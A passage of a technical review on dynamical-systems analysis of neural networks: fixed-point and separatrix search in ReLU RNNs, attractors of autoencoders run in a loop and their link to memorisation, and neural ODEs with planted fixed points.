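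Some boundaries may be too intricate for any smooth function to describe. *Basin Geometry and Reliable Recall of Dynamical Memories in Reservoir Computing* (2026) examines two-dimensional slices of the state space of networks with six or ten memories. Each basin has a solid "head", where small pushes rarely change the outcome, and thin "tentacles" that intermingle with those of other basins. The share of states whose outcome changes under a push of size ε scales as ε^α. A smooth boundary has α = 1, so a push ten times smaller affects a tenth as many states. With α = 0.1, the smaller push would still affect about 79% as many.

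Most of these networks had random recurrent weights, but one with trained recurrent weights showed a similar pattern. In a network with this pattern, ψ might still locate the edge of a basin's head, but the result of a push into the tentacles would depend on details far finer than ψ could represent.

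## ReLU networks fitted to a decision task and to a cortical neuron

An analyst can compute a separatrix of a recurrent ReLU network from the network's weights, without training a second network to learn a Koopman eigenfunction. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative value and leaves a positive one unchanged, so the network is linear as long as no unit's value changes sign.

Researchers often fit these networks to recordings of a system whose equations they don't know, such as a neuron, and then study the network instead. Unlike in the earlier examples, a fixed point may exist in the network but not in the neuron.

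### Solving for fixed points exactly

A piecewise-linear RNN updates its state z by

z(t+1) = Az(t) + W max(0, z(t)) + h,

where A and W are weight matrices, h is a constant, and the maximum acts on each unit separately. Let D be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit whose value is positive and a 0 for each of the others. Then max(0, z) equals Dz, and the update becomes

z(t+1) = (A + WD)z(t) + h.

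D stays the same throughout any region of the state space where no unit changes sign. The Jacobian in such a region is A + WD everywhere, so the linearisation is exact right up to the region's border. A fixed point has to satisfy

z* = (I − A − WD)⁻¹h.

The solution is a fixed point of the network only if its signs match D. Otherwise, it lies outside the region whose equation produced it and is called a virtual fixed point.

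A network with one unit shows how this works:

z(t+1) = 0.5z(t) + max(0, z(t)) + h, with h = −0.2.

For negative z the update is 0.5z − 0.2, and its fixed point at −0.4 is stable because the slope, 0.5, is less than 1. For positive z the update is 1.5z − 0.2, and its fixed point at 0.4 is unstable because the slope, 1.5, is greater than 1. From 0.3 the state moves to 0.25, 0.175, 0.0625 and −0.106 before converging to −0.4. From 0.5 it moves to 0.55 and 0.625 and grows without limit. The basin of attraction of −0.4 is therefore everything below 0.4.

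The two fixed points lie at 2h and −2h. As h rises toward 0 they approach each other, and at h = 0 they meet at the border between the two regions in a border-collision bifurcation. When h is above 0, both solutions have the wrong sign for their regions. With h = 0.1, for example, the equation for negative states gives 0.2 and the one for positive states gives −0.2, so neither is a fixed point. Every state then grows without limit.

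The ghost it leaves is weaker than the one in Sussillo and Barak's smooth example. A state that starts at −1 takes 16 steps to pass 1 when h is 0.01, and 34 steps when h is 0.0001. In the smooth example, the same hundredfold reduction made the passage take ten times as long.

### Searching the regions

A network with 20 ReLU units has 2²⁰ regions, about a million, and one with 100 units has about 10³⁰. Cycles are even harder to find, because a cycle of k steps passes through a sequence of k regions, and a network with M units has about 2^(Mk) such sequences.

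In *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023) introduced SCYFI ("searcher for cycles and fixed points"), which avoids trying every region. It picks a region at random, solves for the fixed point and checks whether the point's signs match the region. If they don't, the fixed point is virtual, and the search moves to the region where that point lies and solves again. After a success or a set number of failures, it restarts from another random region. It searches for cycles in the same way, using a sequence of regions. Without the limit on failures, the search would jump back and forth forever between the two regions of the one-unit network with h = 0.1.

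In networks with two units, the number of region sequences that SCYFI tried grew only linearly with the length of the cycle. To test larger networks, Eisenmann and colleagues gave each one a known fixed point and counted the regions SCYFI tried before reaching it. With weights of a size typical for trained networks, the count grew roughly with the square of the number of units. It grew much more slowly with small weights and faster with unusually large ones.

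SCYFI needs no speed threshold, unlike minimising q, and it locates each point exactly, apart from rounding. But it isn't guaranteed to find every point. With enough random restarts it will eventually try every region, but a 20-unit network needs about 4.8 million restarts for a 99% chance of having started in any given region. Eisenmann and colleagues prove faster convergence only for networks whose weights meet strict conditions.

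### Why the training loss can jump

Training changes the weights in small steps, and one of these steps may take the network across a bifurcation. In the one-unit network, let a be the slope for negative states. The stable fixed point is then h/(1 − a), and its sensitivity to a is h/(1 − a)². With h = −0.2:

| Slope a | Fixed point | Sensitivity to a |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.9 | −2 | −20 |
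| 0.99 | −20 | −2,000 |

The training gradient contains this sensitivity as a factor. As a approaches 1, the fixed point goes to minus infinity and the gradient explodes. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that the same holds for piecewise-linear networks of any size. If a stable fixed point or cycle moves to infinity while one of its eigenvalues reaches 1, the gradient becomes infinite for every starting state in its basin.

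They also state that the gradient vanishes at a border collision, because a weight has no effect when the unit it multiplies is at zero, but their proof covers only those weights. In the one-unit network, for example, the fixed point's sensitivity to h is still 2 when the point reaches the border. A border collision can also make the loss jump, since the fixed point may become unstable as it crosses the border.

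To look for such events, Eisenmann and colleagues fitted a network with 272 parameters to the membrane voltage of a rodent's cortical neuron. Once well trained, the network produced spikes by following a stable cycle of 39 steps. The loss jumped steeply several times during training. Just before one jump, the network was already producing realistic spikes, but then a bifurcation of the exploding kind sent its state toward minus infinity. In another network, fitted to a simulated neuron, a jump coincided with a border collision that changed the behaviour from rest to a cycle.

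These cases show that bifurcations can cause jumps, but not how many jumps they cause. Eisenmann and colleagues examined selected jumps and didn't count how many occurred without a bifurcation. They also cite an earlier study that found no link between the two.

One remedy is generalised teacher forcing, which replaces the network's state during training with a weighted average of that state and one inferred from the data. Giving the inferred state weight α multiplies the Jacobian by 1 − α. If the norms of A and W sum to r > 1, any α above 1 − 1/r rules out the exploding bifurcation. For r = 2, the guarantee requires α above 0.5, though in one example 0.1 was enough to give a smooth loss curve. The guarantee applies only while the state is being averaged with the inferred one, not when the trained network runs on its own.

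### Tracing a boundary from region to region

In 2025 Eisenmann, Monfared and Durstewitz, joined by Alena Brändle, extended their work from locating fixed points to tracing the boundaries between basins. The algorithm in *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* starts from a saddle that SCYFI has found and computes its stable manifold, the set of all states that flow into the saddle. When this manifold is the boundary between two basins, it is called their separatrix.

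Adding a second unit y to the one-unit network gives an example small enough to work by hand:

x(t+1) = 0.5x(t) + max(0, x(t)) + 0.2y(t) − 0.2

y(t+1) = 0.5y(t)

Only x passes through a ReLU, so there are two regions, which meet at x = 0. The stable point is (−0.4, 0), and the saddle, whose eigenvalues are 1.5 and 0.5, is (0.4, 0).

The algorithm begins in the region containing the saddle, where the stable manifold is flat and is spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have magnitude below one. The example has one such eigenvector, (−0.2, 1), so the boundary in this region is the line x = 0.4 − 0.2y, which reaches the border at (0, 2).

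To continue past the border, the algorithm takes points on the known piece and runs the network backward. Any state that leads to a point on the boundary must itself be on the boundary. A backward step requires solving

z(t) = (A + WD)⁻¹(z(t+1) − h),

where D depends on the signs of the unknown earlier state. The algorithm therefore guesses the region, steps back, and steps forward again to check. Take the boundary point (0.1, 1.5). Its predecessor has y = 3. Assuming that x was positive gives x = −0.2, which contradicts the assumption. The equation for negative x gives −0.6, which is consistent, so (−0.6, 3) is on the boundary. When the obvious guesses fail, the algorithm tries regions it has already used and then changes the assumed signs, starting with one unit at a time.

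Once the algorithm has enough points in the new region, it fits a surface through them. For a flat piece it uses principal component analysis, which finds the flat surface closest to a set of points. In the example, the next piece is x = 1.2 − 0.6y, which is steeper than the piece near the saddle. At y = 3 the boundary is therefore at x = −0.6, and a start at (−0.4, 3) escapes. Extending the saddle's eigenvector would have put the boundary at x = −0.2 and wrongly predicted that this start settles at the stable point.

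The new piece ends at (−1.2, 4), where the boundary bends again, to x = 2.8 − y, although no border between regions lies there. The boundary bends because each backward step produces a piece with a new slope. The algorithm approximates such a series of bends with a smooth curved surface. It then repeats the procedure from each new region until it finds no more or reaches a set number of rounds.

### A decision, a chaotic system and a neuron

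The decision network was fitted to a textbook model of two groups of neurons that compete through shared inhibition until one wins. Only six of its 15 units use a ReLU, so its state space is divided into 64 linear regions. The researchers found two stable points, one for each choice, and a saddle whose stable manifold separates the two basins of attraction. This boundary has several flat and curved pieces. It passes 0.34 from one stable point and 0.32 from the other, and the researchers interpret these similar distances as giving the two choices about equal weight.

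With equal input to both groups, the textbook model is symmetric between its two choices, so the distances should be about equal. The 6% difference probably comes from the fit. The distances are also weak evidence of how often the network makes each choice, because that depends on where its state starts and how noise moves it, as well as on the nearest point of the boundary.

At its usual settings, the Lorenz system has a single chaotic attractor, so the saddle's stable manifold shapes the motion but doesn't separate two basins. The researchers fitted a three-unit network to data from the attractor alone. The stable and unstable manifolds of the network's saddle closely resembled those computed from the original Lorenz equations, so the network had recovered structure beyond its training trajectories.

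For the neuron, they fitted a 25-unit network, again with six ReLUs, to voltage recordings from a cortical cell. The network has a stable cycle of 38 steps, which produces the spikes, and a stable fixed point, which corresponds to rest. A 24-dimensional boundary separates their basins. The spiking cycle comes within 2.3 of this boundary, and the resting point is 1.2 from it, so the smallest push that could stop the spiking is about twice as large as the smallest that could start it.

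This claim is more specific than saying that the cell can either rest or spike. But both distances are in the units of the network's state space, so they don't correspond directly to millivolts or to the strength of an injected current, and the researchers did not test the prediction on the cell.

They checked whether their computed boundaries lead to the saddle by running the network from many points and recording how close each run came to it. For each run, they divided the squared distance to the saddle at the closest approach by the squared distance at the start, a ratio that should be near zero for points on the boundary. The score is the share of random states whose ratio is larger than every boundary point's, minus the median ratio on the boundary. A perfect score is 1.

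| Fitted system | Median ratio on the boundary | Share of random states with a larger ratio | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-choice model | 0.00011 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Lorenz system | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Cortical neuron | 0.0000000065 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

For the Lorenz network, a ratio of 0.12 means that a typical point on the computed manifold never came closer to the saddle than a third of its starting distance. In the neuron network, the typical boundary point reached the saddle, but about a quarter of the random states came as close as the worst boundary points. This may partly reflect a weakness of the test, because rounding errors grow along the saddle's unstable directions and push the state away before it arrives.

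### Where the algorithm breaks down

The algorithm works backward, so each state needs exactly one predecessor. Suppose the update were 0.5z for negative z and −1.5z for positive z. Both −0.3 and 0.1 would then lead to −0.15, and a boundary traced backward could split into disconnected pieces. To prevent this, the researchers add a penalty during training when the determinant of a region's Jacobian is negative. Applying it to only 1% of the regions, chosen from those the trajectories pass through, made the network almost entirely invertible. They used the penalty for both the decision and neuron networks. A ReLU network trained without it may not be invertible. For networks whose state jumps erratically between regions, the researchers also offer a slower method that follows many trajectories and groups the points into pieces, but it still has to run the network backward to trace a stable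 manifold.

Fractal boundaries are a more basic obstacle, because no finite set of smooth pieces can reproduce detail that continues at every scale. The algorithm can still sample points on such a boundary, and it can detect chaos by finding where stable and unstable manifolds cross. The researchers found such a crossing in an 80-unit network fitted to a human electrocardiogram, and they conclude that the heart signal is chaotic. But the crossing is in the network, so it is evidence about the heart only if the network's dynamics are also correct outside the recorded data.

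The number of regions doubles with each additional ReLU, so in the worst case the running time does too. Trained networks tend to visit only a small share of their regions, and running time hardly increased when the researchers restricted the search to those. However, this leaves the boundary unknown in the other regions. SCYFI may also miss a saddle, and the map will then lack that saddle's boundary. The algorithm doesn't apply to GRUs or LSTMs, whose gates are smooth functions.

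### Does a fixed point belong to the system or to the fit?

To find out, we can fit networks to a system whose fixed points are already known. Versteeg, Sedler and Pandarinath (2022), in *Expressive architectures enhance interpretability of dynamics-based neural population models*, did this with the Lorenz, Rössler and Arneodo systems, which are chaotic and have three variables each. They used each system's motion to generate random spikes from ten simulated neurons, then trained GRUs and neural ODEs to reconstruct the neurons' firing rates from the spikes.

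On the Arneodo system, a GRU needed ten units to predict firing rates as accurately as a three-dimensional neural ODE. Versteeg and colleagues found that the system's true state explained 94% of the variation in the neural ODE's state, but never more than 69% of the variation in a GRU's state, however many units the GRU had. Much of the GRUs' internal activity therefore had no counterpart in the system that generated the data, even when their predicted firing rates were accurate.

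The fixed points were partly right. Every model that reconstructed the firing rates well had three fixed points for the Lorenz and Arneodo systems and one for Rössler. The eigenvalues were less reliable. Large GRUs had many additional attracting directions at each fixed point, and neural ODEs with more dimensions than the true system tended to have stable oscillations that the system lacks. An analyst who linearised one of these neural ODEs would find an oscillation that exists only in the model, and might look for its function in the brain. The three-dimensional neural ODEs matched the true eigenvalues well overall.

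The neural ODEs performed much worse when Versteeg and colleagues removed either the hidden layer that computes the motion or the direct connection that adds this motion to the previous state. A version that moved in discrete steps did just as well as the original, so the advantage of the neural ODEs didn't come from running in continuous time.

Every architecture had trouble with fixed points in regions where data were sparse. All the models missed the Rössler system's second fixed point, which lies far from its usual trajectories, and struggled with the central Lorenz point, which few trajectories approach. In 2025, the three-unit ReLU network reproduced the manifolds of this Lorenz saddle, but it learned from the Lorenz variables themselves, with a little added noise, whereas the 2022 models had only spikes.

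The gaps can be much larger when a system has several attractors, because a recording that stays in one basin may contain no information about the others. *Out-of-Domain Generalization in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction* (2024) treats each basin as a separate domain for this reason, and notes that reconstruction research has overwhelmingly used test systems with a single attractor. What the fitted resting point shows about the cortical neuron therefore depends on whether the recording included rest as well as spikes.

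Unknown inputs cause a similar problem. In *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, a network fitted to the activity of another network recovered the original's approximate ring attractor, but it received the same inputs as the original during training. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which uses a simulated zebrafish with a known neural circuit, finds that when sensory input drives a circuit, past activity alone is practically never enough to identify the circuit's update rule.

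Newer benchmarks make such checks easier to repeat. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2026) provides simulated datasets with known dynamics and several measures of how well a model recovers them. A Princeton thesis, *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark extended to Neural ODE Models of Perceptual Decision-Making* (2025), added fixed points and their timescales to an earlier version of this benchmark. It found that a model can fit the data without preserving the timescales of the network that produced them. It also found that the measure behind the 94% and 69% figures is reliable for low-dimensional models, so the low scores of the largest GRUs are less certain than the high score of the small neural ODE.

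*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) comes closest to the cortical neuron case. It tests whether models trained on current and voltage can recover the hidden variables and dynamics of the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, the classic description of how a neuron fires. It concludes that, for the models it tested, recovering the hidden state does not guarantee that a model has the right mechanism.

Disturbing the real system provides evidence that a good fit can't provide. Versteeg and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers disturbed neural activity with light and found that fixed points helped predict the circuit's behavior. For the cortical neuron, an experimenter could inject brief currents of different sizes and compare the smallest that starts the spiking with the smallest that stops it. The network would first need the injected current as an input, because a distance of 1.2 or 2.3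 in its state space doesn't specify how much current to inject.

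## Image autoencoders run in a loop

Unlike the networks in the earlier sections, which all update a state in normal use, an autoencoder is a feedforward network. Its encoder E compresses an image x into a shorter list of numbers, the code z = E(x), and its decoder D rebuilds the image from the code. Training reduces the difference between x and the rebuilt image D(E(x)). Image generators such as Stable Diffusion include an autoencoder so they can work on short codes instead of full-size images.

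Fumero, Moschella and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models*, gave autoencoders a vector field by feeding the output back in. Decoding a code z and encoding the result gives a new code of the same length,

f(z) = E(D(z)),

so f(z) − z is a displacement at every point of the code space. Applying f repeatedly moves the code along these arrows, with no further training. If z* is a fixed point of f, the image D(z*) is a fixed point of the whole autoencoder, because encoding it gives z* again. An analyst can therefore look at the attractors as pictures.

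### Training images as attractors

Running an autoencoder in a loop is an older idea. *Memorization in Overparameterized Autoencoders* (2018) reported that autoencoders contract around their training images when they have far more weights than they need. In *Overparameterized Neural Networks Implement Associative Memory*, Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler (2019) trained a ten-layer autoencoder on 500 small photographs until its error was below 10⁻⁸. At each photograph, every eigenvalue of the Jacobian had magnitude below 1, so all 500 were attractors. They also ran the loop from 40,000 other photographs and 20,000 images of random noise and found no spurious attractors, though some of their other autoencoders had them.

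An image that an autoencoder reproduces exactly is a fixed point, but not necessarily a stable one. Radhakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a network with two sigmoid hidden units, trained on a single image x. The trained network maps any multiple cx of the image to another multiple, whose coefficient is 1.395/(1 + e^(−0.929c)). The fixed point is c = 1, where the slope is 0.263, which is below 1, so x is an attractor. Starting from a blank image (c = 0), the first three passes give c = 0.70, 0.92 and 0.98. They also prove that infinitely many other weight settings reproduce x without making it an attractor, so the stability comes from how training chooses the weights. Jiang and Pehlevan later derived conditions under which very wide sigmoid autoencoders store several examples as attractors (*Associative Memory in Iterated Overparameterized Sigmoid Autoencoders*, 2020).

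### Why the loop contracts near data

Fumero and colleagues argue that ordinary training also encourages f to contract. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, lowers an upper limit on the size of the Jacobian, though not necessarily below 1. Training on noisy or partly masked images teaches the network to rebuild the same clean image from slightly different inputs, which makes it less sensitive to those differences.

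Low rank alone doesn't make f contract, although they also count a short code as a source of contraction because it limits the rank of the Jacobian. The best linear autoencoder discards some directions of the image but returns every code unchanged, so f(z) = z and the field is zero everywhere. Training for accurate reconstruction generally moves f toward this identity map, while the penalties and noisy training make it more contractive.

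A map is a contraction if, for some constant C below 1,

|f(a) − f(b)| ≤ C|a − b|

for every two points a and b. Banach's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a contraction of the whole code space has exactly one fixed point, and that every starting code converges to it. There can't be two, because f would leave the distance between them unchanged. An autoencoder with several attractors must therefore fail to contract somewhere between them. The update x + 0.1(x − x³) from the first section is an example: its slope is 0.8 at the attractors −1 and 1, but 1.1 at 0.

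The contraction condition is sufficient but not necessary, although Fumero and colleagues state it as both. For example, the map that doubles every number has a single fixed point, 0, but is not a contraction.

### Does the field point toward common images?

The score is the gradient of the logarithm of a probability density, and it points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. An older result shows that an autoencoder trained to remove a small amount of Gaussian noise moves an image by approximately the noise variance times the score.

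Fumero and colleagues claim a more general link, in which the displacement f(z) − z is locally proportional to the score of q(z), the density of the codes of real images. They assume that q is smooth, that training has reached the optimum of a loss that penalises the Jacobian, and that f contracts throughout a convex region containing all the fixed points. In the proof, they argue only that the displacement points towards higher density, at less than 90 degrees to the score, which is much weaker than proportionality. By Banach's theorem, the region can contain only one fixed point, so the result doesn't cover autoencoders with several attractors.

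There is an exact link for an ideal denoiser, which returns the average of all the clean images that could have produced a noisy one. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, apply such a denoiser repeatedly at a fixed noise level σ. Each step is

M(x) = x + σ²∇log p(x),

where p is the density of the data after blurring by σ. The attractors are the peaks of this blurred density. For two equally common data points at −1 and 1, the formula becomes M(x) = tanh(x/σ²). With σ = 0.5, the attractors lie almost exactly at the two data points. With σ = 0.9, they have moved to about −0.70 and 0.70, and from σ = 1 upward only the one at 0 remains. A trained denoiser only approximates the ideal one, so its attractors may differ from these peaks.

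### Attractors and memorisation

To see how attractors relate to memorisation, Fumero and colleagues trained 30 autoencoders, with codes of 2 to 512 numbers, on three standard image datasets (small photographs, handwritten digits and clothing). They ran the loop from training images, decoded the attractors, and measured the cosine similarity between each decoded attractor and the closest training image. This "memorisation coefficient" was high for codes of 2 to 16 numbers. These short codes also reconstructed test images poorly. With longer codes, the reconstructions improved and the decoded attractors looked less like training images.

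This memorisation differs from the kind Radhakrishnan and colleagues found. Their network had enough capacity to store 500 photographs exactly, whereas a network with a two-number code has too little to rebuild most images well. A blurred, typical digit would also closely resemble some training digit. The coefficient also rose when Fumero and colleagues kept the code at 128 numbers and trained on fewer images, the more usual route to memorisation. A high coefficient is therefore a reason to look for stored images, but it doesn't prove that the network has copied any.

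They also offer an inequality that bounds the squared test error on an image by the squared error of using the nearest attractor's decoded image instead, plus a multiple of the squared distance from the image's code to that attractor. The proof omits a factor of two, which is needed because the squared length of a sum can be twice the sum of the squared lengths. With that correction, the inequality guarantees a small error when each image's code is close to an attractor that decodes to a good likeness of the image. But an autoencoder can also rebuild images well without having such attractors.

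To follow attractors during training, Fumero and colleagues used a separate autoencoder for handwritten digits, with a 128-number code. They ran the loop from 5,000 samples each of training images, test images and Gaussian noise, and counted two end states as the same attractor if their cosine similarity exceeded 0.99. The network started with a single attractor. The number then grew, and for training and test images it levelled off at about the same time as the test error. The attractors reached from noise took longer to settle but became increasingly similar to those reached from training images. Meanwhile, the memorisation coefficient started high and fell.

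Theory makes it plausible that an autoencoder has a single attractor at the start of training. *Randomly initialized autoencoders* (Berlyand, Sarapin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a sufficiently deep and wide random ReLU autoencoder without constant terms almost certainly has one stable fixed point, at zero, which attracts every input. The proof requires the variance of the weights to be less than half the value at which small disturbances stop dying out, so it doesn't cover every common way of initializing the weights.

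The later growth is harder to interpret because, as reconstruction improves, f gets closer to the identity and each pass through the loop changes the image less. A search that stops when the change is small may then end near its starting point, so more starting points would give more apparent attractors. Comparing end states by similarity can't rule out points where the loop is only moving slowly, but checking the eigenvalues at each end state would.

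### Starting from noise

If attractors depend only on the weights, an analyst should be able to learn something about a network without using any images. Fumero and colleagues tested this on the Stable Diffusion autoencoder by running the loop from 4,096 random codes. They then used the resulting attractors as a dictionary, rebuilding a new image's code as a weighted sum of a few of them.

The experiment used 500 test images from each of six datasets, including everyday photographs, satellite pictures and medical slides. On every dataset, the attractors gave a lower error than a random orthogonal basis with the same number of entries. The result also held for the autoencoder of the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

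The attractors evidently carry some information about images, but a random basis carries none, so it is an easy baseline to beat. Many standard dictionaries of simple patterns can also represent images with few entries, and comparing the attractors with one of those would show how much they add. When decoded, the attractors showed textures and geometric patterns instead of recognisable objects. The experiment therefore recovers general properties of images, but gives no evidence that individual training images can be read out of this autoencoder.

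### Detecting unfamiliar images

The path to an attractor may also contain information. Fumero and colleagues took a masked autoencoder, trained to fill in hidden parts of ImageNet photographs, and computed attractors from 2,000 training images. They scored each new image by the average distance from the points on its path to the nearest of these attractors. They then tested whether the score could distinguish ImageNet photographs from four other collections.

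The table gives the share of unfamiliar images that each method wrongly accepted when its threshold accepted 95% of familiar ones.

| Method | SUN397 | Places365 | Textures | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path to attractors | 29.6% | 29.9% | 25.9% | 29.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% | 34.5% | 86.4% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 82% | 88% | 43% | 31% |
| Reconstruction error | 91.8% | 91.6% | 98.4% | 99.2% |

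The path score was best on all four collections, by a wide margin on the two collections of scenes. On iNaturalist, it barely beat the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's features lie from the average, allowing for their usual spread. The nearest-neighbour method is meant to detect local differences but averaged over 2,000 neighbours, so its poor results are weak evidence about well-tuned versions. Testing the score with only the first point of each path would show whether running the loop helps.

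### Is the loop artificial?

The main objection to this approach is that people don't normally run these networks in a loop. Stable Diffusion decodes a finished code once, so the picture doesn't depend on what a thousand further cycles would produce. The attractors may therefore describe the analyst's procedure better than the network's computation.

Small differences in a single pass can produce different attractors. The updates z + 0.001(z − z³) and z − 0.001(z − z³) differ by less than 0.0008 for any z between −1 and 1. When repeated, the first sends almost every start in that range to −1 or 1, while the second sends every start strictly inside it to 0. The same problem occurs in practice. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that one pass over a new image could look like the identity, although repeated passes eventually produced a training image.

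*Déjà-VAE* (Libman, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2026) adds a correction to existing image autoencoders, including Stable Diffusion's, that makes E(D(z)) equal to z, apart from rounding. The corrected decoder makes small changes along image directions that normally vary little, and the corrected encoder uses them to recover the code. The resulting pictures typically differ from the original decoder's by less than 1% of the brightness range. Yet the vector field is now zero everywhere and no isolated attractors remain, so the attractors can't be necessary for what the autoencoder does in a single pass.

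Fumero and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. They come closest when they describe attractors as summaries of the information stored in the weights, but that is a claim about what the network has learned, not how it processes an image. A single displacement is easier to defend than an attractor because it reflects an error the network makes in normal use. *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders* (Weinmann and Klopotek, 2026) runs the same kind of loop on autoencoders trained on a simple model of magnetism and attributes the loop's motion to prediction errors. *DNA* (2026) uses the error from one round trip to help trace which model generated an image.

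Some people do run image autoencoders in a loop, though not on purpose. Editing software may decode a picture after each change and encode it again before the next. Almog, Shamir and Fried (2025), in *REED-VAE*, found obvious damage after only five to ten such cycles, even without any edits. In Libman and colleagues' tests on 179 images, Stable Diffusion 1.5's reconstructions lost 12.48 decibels of accuracy between cycles 5 and 25, which corresponds to roughly an 18-fold rise in squared error. With their correction, the loss was 0.57 decibels. The field is a good description of this drift, but an editing session usually ends long before the picture reaches an attractor. (The objection also doesn't apply to language models designed to repeat their own layers.)

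The best evidence that attractors reveal stored information comes from changing the training data. López Amado and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages, on small photographs. They included 64 of the photographs between 2 and 800 times each and compared the model with one trained without duplicates. For each photograph, they found the highest noise level at which applying the denoiser repeatedly still left the photograph nearly unchanged.

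Photographs with at least eight copies had median levels of 1.04 to 1.43, compared with 0.14 for photographs that appeared once. In the model without duplicates, the levels for the same photographs were 0.12 to 0.27, so the duplication caused the difference. It also affected ordinary use, where about a third of 50,000 generated images were copies of a duplicated photograph. Sharma and Martiniani independently found that memorised images can be unusually stable states of diffusion models (*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, 2026).

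This is good evidence for diffusion models, but the loop isn't always needed to find memorised images. López Amado and colleagues compared 70 known memorised images with 94 controls on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their best loop-based score ranked a memorised image above a control 99.7% of the time. A simpler score, which measures how much the caption changes the model's noise prediction, did so 99.9% of the time. The loop helped more in telling whether a partly memorised image was paired with its own caption or another one, at 93.9% against 69.6% for the better of two simpler scores.

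The loop also detected images that the model had stored but didn't generate, so its attractors can provide information about the weights that the model's normal output doesn't. In another experiment, López Amado and colleagues added ordinary and unusual images to the training data and drew 100,000 samples from each model. Among the added images that never appeared in the samples, the loop flagged 88% of the coloured digits but only 22% to 26% of the ordinary photographs, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unseen images.

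## Neural ODEs built with chosen fixed points or a known region of attraction

Engineers can choose a network's fixed points and what each one represents before training, rather than having to find and interpret them afterward, as with an autoencoder run in a loop. Two designs from 2026 do this with neural ODEs, networks whose output is the rate of change of a state. In one, each fixed point represents a class of images. In the other, the network has a stable point at a chosen location, and a trained function identifies exactly which starting states end there.

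### One fixed point for each class

Pacifico and colleagues built a classifier on the velocity field from the first section,

F(x) = −x + A₁f(A₂x + b₂) + b₁.

One point in the state space is chosen for each class before training. An input, such as an image's list of pixel values, is the starting state. The state follows the network's vector field for a set time T, and the network outputs the class whose point is nearest to the final state. Training minimises the squared distance between the final state and the point for the correct class.

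To make a chosen point p a fixed point, the weights have to satisfy F(p) = 0, which means

A₁s = p − b₁, with s = f(A₂p + b₂).

The vector s lists the activity of the hidden units when the state is at p. If the vectors s for all the classes form the columns of a matrix S, and the vectors p − b₁ form the columns of Y, the conditions become a single equation:

A₁S = Y.

For given values of A₂, b₁ and b₂, this equation is linear in A₁. It has infinitely many solutions when there are more hidden units than classes and the columns of S are linearly independent. To write down all the solutions, Pacifico and colleagues use a QR decomposition, S = QR. The columns of Q have length one and are at right angles to each other, and R is a triangular matrix with an inverse. The solutions are

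A₁ = YR⁻¹Qᵀ + W(I − QQᵀ),

where W can be any matrix of the right size. Multiplying the first term by S gives Y, because QᵀQ = I. Multiplying the second term by S gives zero, because I − QQᵀ removes anything built from the columns of S. Training adjusts W, A₂, b₁ and b₂, and the program recalculates A₁ from the formula at every step. The chosen points therefore stay fixed points throughout training, apart from rounding errors.

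A network with a one-dimensional state and two hidden units shows how much freedom is left. Let the hidden units compute max(0, 2x − 1.4) and max(0, x − 0.2), set b₁ to zero, and plant a fixed point at x = 1. The hidden activities there are 0.6 and 0.8, and the formula gives the output weights

A₁ = (0.6, 0.8) + c(0.8, −0.6),

where the choice of W determines the number c. At x = 1 the weighted sum of the activities is 1 for every c, so F(1) = −1 + 1 = 0. But the slope of F at that point is 1 + c. With c = 0 the fixed point repels nearby states, and with c = −2 it attracts them.

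The same thing happens in many dimensions. W has no effect on A₁S, but it affects the Jacobian −I + A₁DA₂ from the first section. Planting a point therefore sets only its location, and its stability depends on training.

### What planting costs in flexibility

Pacifico, Fanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fixed-Point Constraints in Neural-ODEs*, prove that a network forced to have chosen fixed points can still approximate any continuous velocity field that is zero at those points. The approximation can be as close as desired on any bounded region, provided the network has enough hidden units. The proof starts with an ordinary network that approximates the field well but is slightly wrong at the chosen points. It then adds one hidden unit per point. Together, the added units cancel the errors exactly at those points, and the correction stays small everywhere else.

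They also tested the constraint on a standard model of two competing species, which has two stable points, a saddle and a point that repels in every direction. With all four points built into the network, its error across the whole region was less than a fifth of that of the same network without constraints. A more common approach is to add a penalty for movement at the known fixed points. This reduced the movement there but raised the overall error to between 1.7 and 8.7 times that of the unconstrained network.

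After training until they stopped improving, all versions of the network sent each of 500 test states to the correct stable point, though those without exact constraints settled at slightly wrong positions. For this system, exact constraints improved accuracy near the fixed points, but the networks could learn the basins without them.

### How the planted points become stable

Pacifico and colleagues tested whether training alone would make the planted points attract, using Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. Each picture has 784 pixels, so each of the ten planted points has 784 eigenvalues. They set the initial weights so that all 7,840 eigenvalues had positive real parts, between 0.1 and 1.09, and every point therefore repelled in every direction. After training, all 7,840 had negative real parts. The largest was −0.32, and most were close to −1, the value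 the −x term alone would give.

The training loss contains no term for the eigenvalues. Pacifico and colleagues explain the change by noting that a repelling point pushes nearby states away, which keeps the final distance, and therefore the loss, large. The experiment was a single run, with a test accuracy of 87.5%. However, five networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, gave the same result from ordinary initial weights. All 50 of their planted points were weakly unstable at the start and stable at the end.

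Stability isn't guaranteed, though, because the loss only requires the state to be near the right point at time T. When Pacifico and colleagues placed the points very far from the data, some of them were unstable after training. States passed close enough to these points at time T to get the correct label, then moved away, so accuracy fell when the network ran for five times as long. Computing the eigenvalues reveals this instability, which can't be detected from accuracy at time T.

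### Accuracy, cost and dynamical interpretability

Pacifico and colleagues compared their classifier with ordinary feedforward networks that had exactly the same number of weights.

| Dataset | Planted points | Ordinary network | Computation per image, relative to the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
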